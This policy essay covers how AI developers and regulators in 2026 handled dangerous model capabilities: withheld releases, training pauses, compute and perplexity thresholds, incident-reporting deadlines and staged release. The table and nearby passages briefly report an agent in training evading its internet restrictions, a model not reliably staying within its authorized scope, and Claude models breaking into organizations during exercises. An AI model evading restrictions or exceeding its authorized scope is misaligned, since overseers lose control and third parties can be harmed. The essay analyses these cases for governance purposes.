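In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations that defend important software. OpenAI faced a similar decision with Astra, a model still in development. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber skills in the model. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also from OpenAI, gave this uncertainty and the Hugging Face incident as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the network access and permissions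 of its research systems and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The company also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

On 1 September, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later, first to selected organizations and then more widely. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber abilities. A model at the highest danger level can therefore reach the public if the developer believes the safeguards are good enough.

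| Month in 2026 | Company | What it held back | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Mythos Preview | The model could find and exploit serious software flaws |
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning for models meant for release, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face incident and the results for Astra |
| August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations, and higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks | Claude models had broken into real organizations during exercises |
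| September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent in training had evaded its internet restrictions |
| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope |
| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model, by at least six weeks, and general release of new frontier models | No safety incident, according to Anthropic |

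Reuters reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. It is unclear how long OpenAI's September pause lasted. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* noted at the start of December that OpenAI had not said whether the pause was still in force.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that, under its November measures, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, so that the model cannot immediately speed up work on its successor. Dario Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry but said that even a short wait helps. He also said the delay in pre-training let Anthropic move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

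Capability thresholds explain only some of these decisions. OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards for Astra, but Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without a cyber threshold requiring it. The September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra were responses to things models did or could not be relied on to avoid doing. A list of dangerous abilities gives a company little guidance on how to respond to a model that ignores its instructions.

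### Compute thresholds

Amodei wrote in June 2026 that many safety advocates had favoured policies that kept options open, because nobody knew what form AI's effects would take. Lawmakers also have to decide which models a law covers before anyone has tested those models. They have mostly used training compute as the criterion, which a developer can calculate in advance.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. With the usual approximation C ≈ 6ND, a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text needs

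6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOPs,

just enough to reach the European line.

Improvements after pre-training weaken compute thresholds. Davidson and colleagues found that many techniques, such as better prompting and tools, improved models more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs could then perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ and still fall below the European threshold. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its total, which partly addresses this problem, but running a model for longer on each task doesn't add to its training compute.

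Better training methods can also make models more capable without bringing them above a compute threshold. Zhang and colleagues estimated large gains in mathematics for models with only 13 billion parameters. Pre-training a model of that size takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs even with 15 trillion tokens of text, which is less than an eighth of the European threshold. The threshold would therefore miss a growing number of capable models unless governments lowered it.

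The EU AI Act partly makes up for the limits of its compute threshold. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk for reasons other than compute, including its abilities, its access to tools and its number of users. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can also argue that it does not pose such a risk. Compute then serves as a first filter, a role that suits it because regulators can use it to decide which developers to question, though not to determine what a model can do.

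OpenAI proposed a different measure on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each of a series of thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity is another way of writing the loss L:

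perplexity = e^L.

A loss of 2.10 gives a perplexity of about 8.2, and a loss of 1.86 gives about 6.4. Unlike compute, perplexity reflects better training methods, and developers can forecast it. But a model's loss does not show which skills it has. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI suggests that the first threshold should concern how well people can monitor a model, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve.

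### What the laws require

The European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can fine a developer for breaches up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

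The Act's Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for other risks, using what they know about the model and about past incidents. Their evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. Signatories also need a safety margin in case tests understate a model's abilities or the model later improves.

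The Code is the most direct legal answer to unknown abilities because it requires developers to look for them. But developers may still miss them, and a regulator may struggle to tell a serious search from a superficial one.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. These developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Several of the most serious surprises of 2026 occurred before release, when a law covering only public products would not have applied.

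The law lets the company choose its safeguards. It forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2 per cent of the year's total. OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

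New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee those developers.

All three regimes require reports of serious incidents, with different deadlines:

| Rules | Deadline for the first report |
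|---|---|
| European Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches; 10 for deaths; 15 for other serious harm |
| California | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | 72 hours |

Incident reports are especially useful for unexpected abilities because nobody needs to have named the ability beforehand. Other developers can use a report to look for the same problem in their own models. But a developer can report an incident only after it happens, and only if they notice it. Anthropic took seven months to discover one of the break-ins by its models.

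In the United States, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord supports internal controls and outside auditors but so far has no legal force. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. The legislation would also limit how fast AI systems may improve their successors and how fast the whole industry may advance.

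### Staged release and time to adapt

In a staged release, a developer starts with a few trusted users and admits more as it learns what the model can do. The developer can watch real use while mistakes affect only a few people, and can withdraw access if something goes wrong. This helps with abilities that nobody listed in advance. It works only while the developer controls the model, since nobody can recall published weights.

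Restricted access also gives other people time to prepare. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Software companies could use it to fix flaws, and a health service could use it to get better at detecting new diseases. Developers can't keep most abilities scarce forever, so the value of a restriction depends largely on what others do in the meantime.

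The length of the buffer depends partly on how soon open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that the best open models had trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months on several benchmarks. In October 2025 it estimated an average lag of about three months on its Capabilities Index. The two figures use different measures, so they don't prove that the lag has shrunk. The lag can also vary widely between skills, and an open model might match a closed one on general tests long before it could carry out the same cyberattack.

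The length of the lag matters because early access helps defenders only if they can act before attackers can download a model with the same skill. Suppose defenders need one month to find a flaw with a new model, one month to write a repair, and three months to get most users to install it. With a 12-month lag, they finish seven months before attackers can download such a model. With a three-month lag, many users remain exposed for two months.

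A company also has little control over how long the buffer lasts. Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also well above the earlier trend in cyber skills. Once another developer has a similar model, its decisions matter as much as the first developer's.

### Can such rules hold?

Lists of thresholds miss abilities that nobody has named. Anthropic's list, for example, omits cyberattacks. Defenders of if-then commitments can reply that a list is only a minimum. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even though it had no cyber threshold, and measures such as monitoring, staged release and incident reports apply to any ability. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the company noticing the ability and choosing to act. A company under more financial pressure might have released the model without breaking any rule.

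Companies also judge their own risk assessments. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether an assessment is adequate. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve any assessment that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic's policy requires outside review if the Trust asks for it, or if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the company has removed important information from the public report.

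METR's review shows that outsiders can reach a different conclusion when they get access. But they still depend on the company, since Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published review. METR kept the right to disclose whether those removals affected its findings, and Mowshowitz reports that the removed material included some of the evidence most important to METR's conclusions about risk. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points they can't check, though this is still better than having only the company's word.

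Competition can weaken developers' promises, as it did with Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI also has an exception. Fortune reported in 2025 that the company would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Each exception makes sense, because one company's restraint achieves little if others go ahead. Together, though, they mean that one careless developer could free the others from their promises.

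The pauses of 2026 are evidence that developers sometimes slow down despite competition. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and Anthropic delayed pre-training even though no safety incident had prompted it. But these pauses were voluntary and mostly lasted weeks, and OpenAI says it made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Rules that bind every developer would remove that uncertainty. Altman and Brockman ask for shared standards but, as Webtekno observes, propose no way to enforce them.

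Precaution also has drawbacks. The skills that let Mythos Preview attack software also made it better at repairing software, so organizations without access went without a useful tool. A company that acts whenever it can't rule out a danger will sometimes hold back a safe model. Amodei considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because of AI's benefits for medicine and science.

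Developers can reduce what users lose without giving up the precaution. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first, and OpenAI released Astra with its advanced cyber skills blocked, so most users lost only one kind of help. If the danger turns out to be real, a delay of a few weeks also does less harm than a release that nobody can reverse. The right length for a delay depends on what the developer can learn or repair in that time. Anthropic's 18,000 security fixes suggest that six weeks can be useful, but nobody has published a comparable estimate of what users lost by waiting.
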